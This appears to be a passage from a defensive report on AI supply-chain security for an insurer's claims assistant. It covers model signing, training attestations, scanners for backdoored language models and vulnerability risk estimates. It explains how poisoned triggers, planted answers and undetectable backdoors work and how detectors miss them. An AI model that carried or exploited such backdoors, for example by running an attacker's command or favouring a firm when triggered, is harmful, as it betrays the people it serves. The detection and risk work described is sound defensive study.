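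SBOMs can also contain honest mistakes. Radanliev and colleagues cite earlier research in which different SBOM generators produced different lists from the same software. CISA's guidance doesn't cover the accuracy and completeness of SBOMs, but it suggests that companies use tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components. This can work for software because the program contains the libraries, but it doesn't work for training data, which the customer usually doesn't have.

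The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AIBOM isn't enough on its own and that companies should link it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Models and datasets have no standard equivalent of the scanners and advisories that exist for software libraries, so even if the insurer lists its datasets accurately, it has no standard way to check them for known problems.

### What a signature proves

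A signature lets customers check some of what an AIBOM claims without relying on the publisher's word. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, introduced a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. Publishers can use it with several kinds of key, including those from Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the process has five steps:

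1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher, or its automated training pipeline, proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that links a signing key to that identity. The certificate expires soon afterwards.
3. The software signs the list of hashes with the key.
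4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. The customer calculates the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.

One signature covers the whole list, so an attacker can't keep the signed weights and swap in a different configuration file. Publishers can also watch the log for models that someone has signed in their name without permission, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains.

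The fifth step is easy to do badly because a valid signature may not be the publisher's. An attacker who takes over an abandoned Hugging Face account can sign a malicious model with their own identity, and the signature will be valid. The insurer would notice only if it had specified whose signature it expected. The signing software takes the expected identity as an input, but the insurer still has to get it from a reliable source, such as the publisher's website.

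A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model as usual. LiteLLM's malicious October release was also signed. A signed pickle file can still contain harmful code, so companies need to scan it.

The signature on an original model does not cover a compressed copy, because compression changes the weights and therefore the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) discusses this problem. The insurer could verify the original and compress it on its own servers. If it downloads a compressed copy from a stranger, it can verify at most that the stranger signed it.

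Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Hugging Face has long let users sign changes to their models, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that in early 2024 the site didn't publish the keys outsiders needed to check those signatures. Customers had to rely on the site to tell them whether a signature was valid.

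### Signed claims about training

An attestation is a signed statement about how a component was made. For example, a publisher might attest that a set of weights was produced by running a particular training program on a particular dataset. The model-signing format didn't include this information when it was introduced, but its developers planned to add training data sources and other details.

Safronov and colleagues propose a framework, TAIBOM, to link these statements. In the insurer's case, its software would first sign separate hashes of the closed claims, the contractor's examples, the training code and the list of packages the code uses. After training, it would sign the new weights together with references to the data and code that produced them. A final link would connect the weights to the software that runs the assistant.

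The insurer could then trace the assistant back to its data, or trace a flaw forward to the models it affects. If a serious bug were discovered in a training library, for instance, the insurer could find every model it had trained with that library. An ordinary SBOM of the assistant might not list the library, because the assistant can run without it.

Safronov and colleagues also say that TAIBOM can help detect data poisoning, but this is true only if the poisoning happens after somebody signs the data. If the contractor's examples were already poisoned when they arrived, the insurer would sign the poisoned version and every later check would pass.

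Signing an enormous dataset is also slow, so Safronov and colleagues suggest checking a sample. Suppose an attacker replaces 250 documents scattered through a signed dataset, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. A random check of 1% of the documents would have about a 92% chance of including at least one replacement, compared with about 22% for a check of 0.1%. An attacker who knew which documents were in the sample could avoid replacing them, and the check would find nothing.

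Attestations depend on the honesty of whoever signs them. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "trusted" in their framework doesn't mean completely secure. They also leave open how to withdraw a dataset's attestations after someone discovers it was poisoned, which is when customers would need the framework most.

Some research systems rely less on the signer. Erfan and colleagues mention AICert, which uses the computer's hardware to produce proof of the training settings, the dataset hashes and the model's outputs. That would make it harder for a developer to lie about which files it used, but it wouldn't show whether those files were poisoned.

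### What providers of closed models disclose

Under the G7 guidance, a company that uses a model through an API and has no file to hash should mark the hash as unknown. The company has to rely on what the provider publishes or agrees to in a contract.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The insurer can learn from this summary what kinds of sources a provider used, which may help it decide whether to ask further questions about personal data or copyright. But the summary isn't detailed enough to show whether a particular web page was in the training data, or whether the provider collected images from a domain after it changed hands.

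The G7 guidance asks for more detail about each dataset:

- where it came from and how the developer collected it
- how the developer cleaned and labelled it
- whether it includes personal, sensitive or copyrighted material
- its licence and its hash

Providers could supply much of this without revealing the data. A hash of a private dataset tells outsiders almost nothing about its contents, but it commits the provider to one version. An investigator who later got access to the data could use the hash to check that the provider had not removed anything. But the provider would have to publish the hash before any dispute arose, and the guidance is voluntary. The guidance also allows a link to existing documentation for several fields, including the one on how the model was trained, so an AIBOM could meet the minimum by linking to a page with very little information.

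Closed models also change often. CISA warns that issuing a new SBOM for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm the provider and its customers. It suggests that customers could instead request a current copy through an API. The same approach could work for models, but the customer would still have to trust that the AIBOM describes the model answering its requests.

According to Sharif, no system in commercial use proves which version of a model produced a given answer. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposing that providers sign each answer together with the identity of the model that produced it. If the insurer's assistant suddenly began to make strange mistakes, signed answers could show whether the provider had changed the model. The draft is one person's proposal, though, and providers are not obliged to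 adopt it.

### What a customer still can't learn

Even with an open-weight model, the insurer depends on the publisher's account of how the base model was made. A customer could in principle test that account by repeating the training, but this would require all the data and code, which few publishers release, and far more computing power than most companies could justify. Even then, small differences in how processors carry out calculations can lead to slightly different weights, so the two models' hashes might not match even if the publisher's account is true.

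Even with a complete and truthful list of datasets, the insurer could not tell whether the model was safe. "Common Crawl" is an accurate entry whether or not the archive contained planted comments when the developer downloaded it. To check for poisoned data, the insurer would need the documents themselves and probably some idea of what to look for.

By contrast, the insurer can record its own fine-tuning as it happens. Radanliev and colleagues describe software that automatically records which libraries a program loads, calculates hashes of the model and its output, and looks up known vulnerabilities. In their tests, it found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have, and most of those it missed involved undocumented dependencies or unclear version numbers. The tests were controlled, and the main example was a cancer-prediction model much simpler than a language model, so a company should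 expect to do some of the work by hand.

The insurer should calculate and store a hash of its fine-tuning data just before each training run. This step is the most important and the easiest to automate. Claims databases change every day, so a year later the insurer may be unable to reconstruct which records its model was trained on.

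## Can testing reveal a planted behaviour in a finished model?

Testing can find some planted behaviours, but it cannot prove that a model has no backdoor. In the best results of 2026, scanners found most of the simple backdoors in a set of small open-weight models, with few or no false alarms. Scanners do worse when a backdoor works only some of the time or responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

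### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A tester sees a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger. Poisoned models score about as well as clean ones on benchmarks, so a normal evaluation does not reveal the backdoor.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every million inputs, and the insurer tests its assistant on 10,000 inputs chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is about 1%:

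```text
1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995
```

For a 95% chance of producing the behaviour at least once, the insurer would need about 3 million tests, or about 30 million if the backdoor worked on only a tenth of the inputs that contain the trigger. Somebody would also have to recognise the bad answer, which is easy with gibberish but hard with a subtle flaw in a program.

Even this calculation is generous, because an attacker can choose a string that nobody would type by chance. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token triggers. Testers cannot try them all, so detection methods need a way to narrow the search.

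Backdoors often respond to only part of their trigger, which makes them easier to find by testing. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to any three of the tokens, though Phi-4-mini was harder to set off.

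The main methods differ in what the tester must have and what has to be true for them to work:

| Method | Access the tester needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a trigger or a planted answer | The weights or, for some methods, an API that returns token probabilities | The trigger or the answer is short and fixed |
| Examine activations | The weights, and software that records what happens inside the model | The tester has inputs that set off the backdoor |
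| Compare a model with its base | Both sets of weights | The base is sound, and the planted change stands out from ordinary fine-tuning |
| Recover training examples | The weights and tokenizer | The model has memorized the poisoned examples |

### Searching for a trigger or a planted answer

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop tests for planted behaviours. NIST trained clean and backdoored models and ran the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach. This method starts with a guess at the trigger and changes it step by step to make a suspicious output more likely. It needs a lot of computing power and struggles with triggers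 that vary.

The team that won both language-model rounds searched for the planted answer instead. A model that has learned to give one fixed answer has also learned that each word of it strongly predicts the next. The team's detector, BAIT, takes many ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the model's answer. If the planted answer is "Approve this claim immediately", then once BAIT tries "Approve", the model may assign unusually high probability to the rest, whatever the prompt and without the trigger. BAIT therefore only has to try every first token rather than every possible trigger.

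Reese and colleagues measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. BAIT scored 1.00 in the language-model rounds and averaged 0.98 in its developers' tests, which used 125 models. Five older search methods that BAIT's developers adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

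The same report calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis" despite the perfect score, which came from a competition that was easier than real life. Its language models had about 7 billion parameters, and NIST included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all of which had scored 1.00, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

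A customer's own fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place but make it far weaker than NIST required, as clean training did in Zhan and colleagues' agents. The insurer should therefore scan a base model before fine-tuning it, when a backdoor is probably at its strongest. A second scan afterwards could still catch a backdoor introduced by poison in the insurer's own data.

### Recovering the poisoned examples

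Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that makes a model repeat some of its training data. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
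3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

In simplified form, the score for a candidate x is:

```text
score(x) = average over prompts of (γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D)
```

A is how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. H is the model's entropy, or uncertainty about what to write next. D is how likely the model's normal answer still is once the candidate is in the prompt. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of its answer, and becomes less likely to give its normal answer.

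The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of the six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had poisoned all but two of the backdoored ones themselves.

They also compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. The table gives the detection rates they report for fixed-phrase backdoors.

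| Model family (number backdoored) | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M (6) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner led in every model family, but its developers chose the models and ran the comparison. BAIT's rates also don't match the stated numbers of models (92% is 12 out of 13, for instance), so the columns may not cover exactly the same models. The difference on Llama is too small to show which scanner is better.

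The first three steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the planted behaviour. They say the same of the whole method, but the fourth step needs a measure of change that suits the behaviour. They used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that quietly recommended one repair firm would need a third. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed answers and recommends it as one defence among several.

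Triggers without fixed wording are a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers did not run the whole scanner, but its later steps can't find a trigger that the first step misses.

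A recovered trigger can also help trace where the behaviour was planted. If the scanner found a trigger in the insurer's claims model, the insurer could search its fine-tuning data for the same string and check whether the examples containing it came from the labelling contractor. If a base model's training data is secret, only its developer could search that data.

### Examining activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes an input. In TrojAI, evaluators trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from these numbers whether a backdoor was active. The AUC measures how well the probes distinguished between inputs, not between models. It averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993, when the evaluators used the best layer for each backdoor, which slightly inflates the result. In most cases, the signal was clear by about the fourth of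 32 layers.

The result depended on how the backdoor was trained. The average was 0.998 when the planted answer always came straight after the trigger in the training text, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

The evaluators needed inputs containing the trigger to train these probes, and a customer who had those would already have found the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It used sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into distinct features, on models that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. The features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But these features did not necessarily control the language switch, so turning them off might not stop it.

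Inspecting a model on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal a planted behaviour. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that in BERT, an older language model, attention concentrates on the trigger only when the trigger is in the input. Tests of a model's internal activations are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service, or for investigating an incident that has already supplied some examples of the behaviour.

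Sometimes a company knows which action it fears but not what would trigger it. For example, the insurer might want to know whether anything could make its agent approve a fraudulent payment. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that it is a particular year. They looked for changes to the model's activations that produced the bad action, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

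### Comparing a model with its base

If a third party has fine-tuned a model from a well-known base, a company can compare the two models' weights. Any backdoor the third party added must be somewhere in the differences. The comparison can't reveal flaws in the base itself, and legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

One way to tell a backdoor's traces from normal variation is to train a detector on many models already known to be clean or backdoored. The TrojAI teams found that this method was fast because the detector examines the weights without running the model. It worked best on small models, and in large ones the traces became too faint to distinguish.

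A company without a trustworthy base model can make its own models for comparison. One of TrojAI's most successful methods for testers with little data was to train several "student" models on the suspect model's output. If the suspect model had a backdoor, it differed from its students in ways a statistical test could detect.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that recovers part of a backdoor's trigger from the fine-tuned weights. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models tested were small, with roughly 360 million parameters each. The method ranks a token first even in a clean model, so someone still has to test whether that token changes the model's behaviour. It also failed in both trials against an attacker who had prepared for it. Detectors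 often have this weakness, and attackers can study published ones.

### What an alarm means

Clean models can also have something like a backdoor. A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, such as always expecting cows to stand on grass, and an attacker who notices can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and report that they caused false alarms throughout the programme. An alarm therefore doesn't prove sabotage, although the insurer would want to fix a serious shortcut whether or not someone planted it.

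False alarms matter most to anyone who scans a whole hub. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner finds 88% of them, as Microsoft's did with fixed phrases. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models, it would report about 9 real backdoors and 100 false ones. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, so nobody yet knows whether it is below 1%.

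A company that scans five models can investigate each alarm by hand. This is easier if the scanner supplies a trigger rather than just a suspicion score, because the company can add the trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict sense. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key for altering any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

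They call such a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same results for honest and backdoored models:

```text
| P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model) | ≤ a negligible amount
```

They give two kinds of construction. The first works for any classifier. The firm adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid one. Without the signing key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. The proof covers only testers who can send inputs and see outputs, not those who can inspect the model's workings.

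The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the result is undetectable for two simple kinds of model: those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

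These results don't rule out finding the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models so far. The theorem shows only that a malicious trainer can build some undetectable backdoors. The stronger result has not been proved for the large networks behind language models. It also requires the attacker to control the training process, which someone who only posts poisoned web pages doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

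*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model learns its trigger rule only from the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on four models with 7–9 billion parameters, the attacker could plant an easy secret rule and the defender could learn it, but neither succeeded with a cryptographically hard one.

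The proof is of limited help to customers because it assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as containing the trigger or not, which most customers lack. It also concerns working out the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. The theoretical limit is therefore a stronger reason to be careful about who supplies a model than to give up on scanning for poisoned data.

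### What a customer can test through an API

A customer who can only send prompts can't use Microsoft's scanner, weight comparison or activation probes. BAIT can work remotely, but only if the provider returns token probabilities and lets the customer choose how an answer begins. Its developers tried it on three OpenAI models, but they had backdoored all three through the company's fine-tuning service, so the trial couldn't measure how often BAIT wrongly flags clean commercial models. ICLScan needs only prompts and answers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected their fixed-phrase backdoors only when they supplied the exact planted behaviour.

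The customer's main advantage is that it knows which triggers an attacker would probably use against it. The insurer can test prompts that contain its own name, its products, its usual file paths and the names of firms it pays. It doesn't need the exact trigger if the backdoor responds to a family of inputs, like the file paths that set off the agents Hu and colleagues poisoned. The largest of those agents gave the planted command about half the time, so five varied prompts would expose such a backdoor about 97% of the time if the results were independent. The insurer should run these tests in an isolated environment, because an agent that reveals the backdoor does so by trying to run an attacker's command.

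Paired prompts can reveal subtler behaviour. The insurer could submit the same claim twice, changing only the name of the repair firm, and compare the recommendations over many repetitions. The insurer would need to investigate any consistent difference, although it could come from ordinary bias in the training data rather than a planted behaviour. The insurer should keep these prompts and run them again whenever the provider changes the model.

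Live use will cover far more inputs than any test. An assistant that handles 50,000 requests a day would meet a one-in-a-million trigger about once every 20 days, so its actions are worth logging and the unusual ones worth checking. For checks that require the model's weights, the insurer has to ask the provider which scans it ran, what kinds of backdoor they can find, and how often they flagged clean models.

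## How can the exposure of one deployment be estimated?

A company can roughly quantify the risk from known software flaws and malicious releases, but not the chance that somebody poisoned its model's training data. For poisoning, it has to assess how much harm the model could do if it misbehaved. In both cases, the exposure depends heavily on what the flawed component can access, which no public score takes into account.

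### The procedure

An assessment works best for one service at a time, such as the insurer's claims assistant. It has six steps:

1. List the components. The SBOM and AIBOM are a good start, but the list also needs the build server and the tools that scan, test and package the software.
2. Draw the dependency graph, which links each component to whatever it needs. Follow each chain until it ends in something the company made or something it can't inspect.
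3. Look up the known flaws and work out which ones an attacker could reach in this configuration.
4. List the data, credentials, networks and tools that each component can access.
5. Estimate how likely each flaw is to cause an incident within a fixed period, such as a year, and how much harm would follow.
6. Record what is unknown, why, and who could find out.

For the insurer, the second step might produce this graph:

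```text
claims assistant
├── application ── orchestration library ── transitive packages
├── gateway ── LiteLLM ── transitive packages
├── model server ── vLLM ── PyTorch and other packages
└── fine-tuned model
    ├── closed claims, contractor's examples
    └── base model ── pretraining data (unknown)

build server ── scanner, installer
    (can change all the software above)
```

The March attack reached LiteLLM through a scanner in its build pipeline, but a graph of only the running service would omit the build server.

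Outsiders can't do the fourth step for the insurer, because a security advisory doesn't list what the flawed component can access at a particular company. Of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled, 20 involved "excessive agency", meaning a model had more power to act than was safe, and 12 of those also had the "supply chain" label.

### What the vulnerability scores measure

Suppose it is late June 2026 and the insurer's gateway still runs LiteLLM 1.82.6. Its scanner reports two serious flaws.

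The first, CVE-2026-42208, is an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) gives it a severity score of 9.3 and reports that attackers exploited it within days of disclosure. The second, CVE-2026-42271, lets any logged-in user run commands on the gateway's machine, and The Hacker News (2026) gives it a score of 8.7. Version 1.83.7 fixes both.

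These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 severity scale maintained by the non-profit FIRST. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the Base score measures severity, not risk. A company can adjust the score with Threat metrics, which cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and Environmental metrics, which cover the company's own setting. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) offers a calculator for these adjustments but doesn't supply the values. A scanner that copies a published Base score will therefore show 9.3 whether the gateway is open to the internet or on an isolated network.

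FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that CVSS can't combine the scores of several flaws. Summing or averaging a server's scores produces a number with no clear meaning.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains that EPSS's training data comes from a small number of security companies that monitor their customers' networks. A score of 10% therefore means a 10% chance that these companies will see an attack somewhere, not that the insurer will suffer one.

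Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that only about 6% of published vulnerabilities have ever shown signs of exploitation. Fewer than 5% of those reached more than a tenth of organisations, which comes to about 0.3% of all published vulnerabilities.

EPSS's designers left past exploitation out of the model's inputs so that it would predict new attacks better. As a result, its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, including both of the insurer's. Mell and Spring advise companies not to rely on EPSS alone.

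Known-exploited lists cover those flaws. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains the criteria for the best-known list, the KEV catalogue. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. Even a failed attack on a decoy machine counts as evidence, but published attack code doesn't. Both LiteLLM flaws are in the catalogue.

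A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that the flaw is safe. In December 2024 the catalogue contained 1,228 vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of all those with CVE IDs. It covers only products relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure, so it may list few flaws in specialised AI software.

Mell and Spring propose taking the highest of three values for each flaw v:

```text
P(v) = max( EPSS(v), KEV(v), LEV(v) )
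```

KEV is 1 if the flaw is in the catalogue and 0 if it isn't. LEV is an estimate, based on past EPSS scores, of the probability that somebody has already observed exploitation. Its margin of error is unknown. For both LiteLLM flaws P is 1, so exploitation has certainly happened somewhere. The insurer still has to judge whether exploitation could happen on its own gateway.

Suppliers can help with that judgement by publishing VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements, machine-readable notices that mark a product as affected by a known flaw, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A vendor whose product runs vLLM on one server with default settings could mark it as not affected by the messaging flaw in the older engine, but that statement would no longer be reliable if the customer changed those settings. Radanliev and colleagues describe efforts to link AIBOMs with VEX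 and to take configuration into account.

### Why a poisoned dataset has no score

EPSS scores only vulnerabilities with CVE IDs, and a VEX statement has to refer to a known vulnerability. A poisoned dataset normally has no identifier. It also couldn't easily meet the criteria for the KEV catalogue, because exploitation might look like an ordinary wrong answer and a corrected dataset wouldn't repair the models already trained on the old one.

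A poisoned dataset could be scored with CVSS, but CVSS has no fields for the facts that matter most, such as how many poisoned documents the dataset contains or whether the behaviour they cause survives fine-tuning.

Seven of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled involved data or model poisoning, mostly in software that retrieves documents for a model. Unsafe deserialization was the weakness that most often accompanied the poisoning label. These advisories describe faulty code, so a company would still need another way to judge the data itself.

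The scores can't warn of a malicious release that nobody has discovered yet either.

### Which flaws to fix first

The insurer's gateway accepts connections only from the company's own network, so CVE-2026-42208 is less urgent than it would be on a public gateway. But an attacker who gets onto the network probably doesn't need a valid key, because the flaw is in the code that checks keys. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), includes CISA's judgement that attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, can automate the attack, and can take total control of the affected software.

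CVE-2026-42271 has a lower score but may be as dangerous here. Exploiting it requires a login, and each of the insurer's applications has one. A malicious package in any of them could use that login to exploit the flaw and take over the gateway.

One update fixes both flaws, so the insurer should install it without any waiting period, then check the gateway's logs and replace the keys stored on the gateway.

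Few companies can treat every flaw this urgently. Mell and Spring cite research in which companies fixed about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month, while attackers had exploited only 5% of all vulnerabilities. Companies could in principle keep up if they always fixed the exploited ones first.

When the insurer records a decision, it should also save the date and version of each score it used. The EPSS score in cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* (2026) rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 of EPSS came out. The new model probably caused the jump, but someone who later compared the two scores without knowing their versions could mistake it for a surge in attacks.

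### The chance of installing a malicious release

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package and it stays available for w hours. If a company's unpinned builds happen at random times, averaging r per hour, about rw builds will happen in that period. The chance of at least one is:

```text
P(install) = 1 − exp(−r × w)
```

The next table applies this to a company with one build a day (r = 1/24) and to one with 24 builds a day (r = 1).

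| Hours available | One build a day | 24 builds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 53% |
| 1.73 (October attack on LiteLLM, PyPI package) | 7% | 82% |
| 2 | 8% | 86% |
| 2.53 (March attack, by PyPI's count) | 10% | 92% |

HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) estimates roughly 45 minutes for March, which is close to the first row. At one build a day, a company that used this estimate instead of PyPI's count would understate its risk by about two-thirds.

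The formula assumes that every build downloads the newest version, with no saved copy from an earlier build. It also assumes that builds run at random times, which is often wrong. A daily build at 02:00 UTC would have missed both attacks on LiteLLM, while a daily build at noon UTC would have been hit by both. Unpinned builds run every hour, on the hour, would also have installed both malicious versions.

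The rate r has to cover every machine that installs the package, including developers' laptops. If the insurer has 20 services that each build once a day, the chance that at least one installs a release that is available for two hours is 81%, compared with 8% for a single service.

These percentages apply to a single attack. Across both LiteLLM attacks in 2026, the chance of installing at least one malicious version was about 16% with one build a day and 99% with 24 builds a day. Two attacks on one package are too few to estimate how many to expect next year.

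Pinning changes r from the rate of builds to the rate of deliberate updates. If the insurer pins LiteLLM and its dependencies by hash and moves to the newest version once a month, it has about a 0.3% chance of installing a release that is available for two hours, however many builds it runs.

A waiting period of c hours shortens the time during which the company could install the release:

```text
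P(install) = 1 − exp(−r × max(0, w − c))
```

With a three-day wait, the company has no chance of installing a malicious release that the registry removes within three days. If nobody notices the malware for five days, the company is exposed for the last two. With one build a day, the wait then only reduces its chance of installing the malware from over 99% to 86%.

Some practical evidence supports waiting. According to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026), the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security holds PyPI packages back for three days and says no user of its service suffered harm in the October attack. The company sells the service, but the reported result matches the formula's prediction for a release that PyPI removed within two hours.

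### Combining the risks of several components

If incidents in different components are independent and component i has a probability pᵢ of causing one this year, the chance of at least one incident is:

```text
P(at least one) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)
```

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the (1 − pᵢ) values together. Small risks add up, so 300 packages with a 0.1% risk each have a combined risk of 26%.

Incidents are often not independent, however. Between 19 and 24 March, TeamPCP compromised two scanners, Trivy and KICS, as well as LiteLLM. HackerNoon reports that the group took over all 35 version labels on KICS's GitHub add-on. A researcher quoted by ITPro counted five software ecosystems in the wider campaign. A company that used all three tools would have been exposed to the same attacker through three suppliers.

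Suppose the insurer estimates this year's risk at 5% for its gateway, 3% for its build tools and 2% for its model server. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 9.7%, and the chance of all three is 0.003%.

Now suppose the estimates already include a 2% chance of a campaign that hits all three. The insurer can treat this shared cause, s, as a separate item and use qᵢ for the risk that remains in each component:

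```text
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s) × ∏(1 − qᵢ)
```

The chance of at least one incident falls to 6.0%, because several of the incidents now happen together. But the chance of all three rises more than 600-fold, from 0.003% to 2%. This matters if the insurer expects one component to protect it when another fails, such as a scanner that should detect a malicious gateway.

The insurer should therefore look for causes that components share, such as a maintainer, a publishing key, a build server or a base model. It usually can't estimate s precisely, but it can calculate the result for several values and see whether its decision changes.

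### Scenarios for flaws in training data

The chance that poisoned data harms the insurer is a product of several probabilities:

```text
P(harm) = P(poison got into the training data)
        × P(the behaviour survived later training)
        × P(the trigger appears in use)
        × P(the resulting action does harm)
```

Each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence about the second, but nobody has measured the first for commercial models, so the insurer can't calculate an overall probability.

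The insurer can still estimate the harm by assuming that the model misbehaves and asking what it could do with its tools and permissions.

| What the assistant may do | What it could do if it misbehaved | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Write summaries for claims handlers | Leave out facts or favour one repair firm | Handlers who check the original file, regular audits |
| Search every customer's records | Reveal one customer's details in another's file | Access to only one claim at a time |
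| Approve payments | Pay fraudulent claims | A payment limit and a second approver |
| Run commands | Download and run an attacker's program | An isolated environment with no credentials or outside connection |

Suppose the model recommends overpaying whenever a claim names a certain repair firm. The insurer handles 2,000 claims a week and 1% of them name the firm. Handlers miss half of the bad recommendations, each of which costs $800, and the insurer discovers the problem after 26 weeks:

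```text
2,000 × 1% × 50% × $800 × 26 = $208,000
```

All these figures are invented, but the formula shows which ones matter. If an audit found the pattern after two weeks, the loss would be $16,000. If the assistant could approve payments without a handler, the loss over 26 weeks would double to $416,000.

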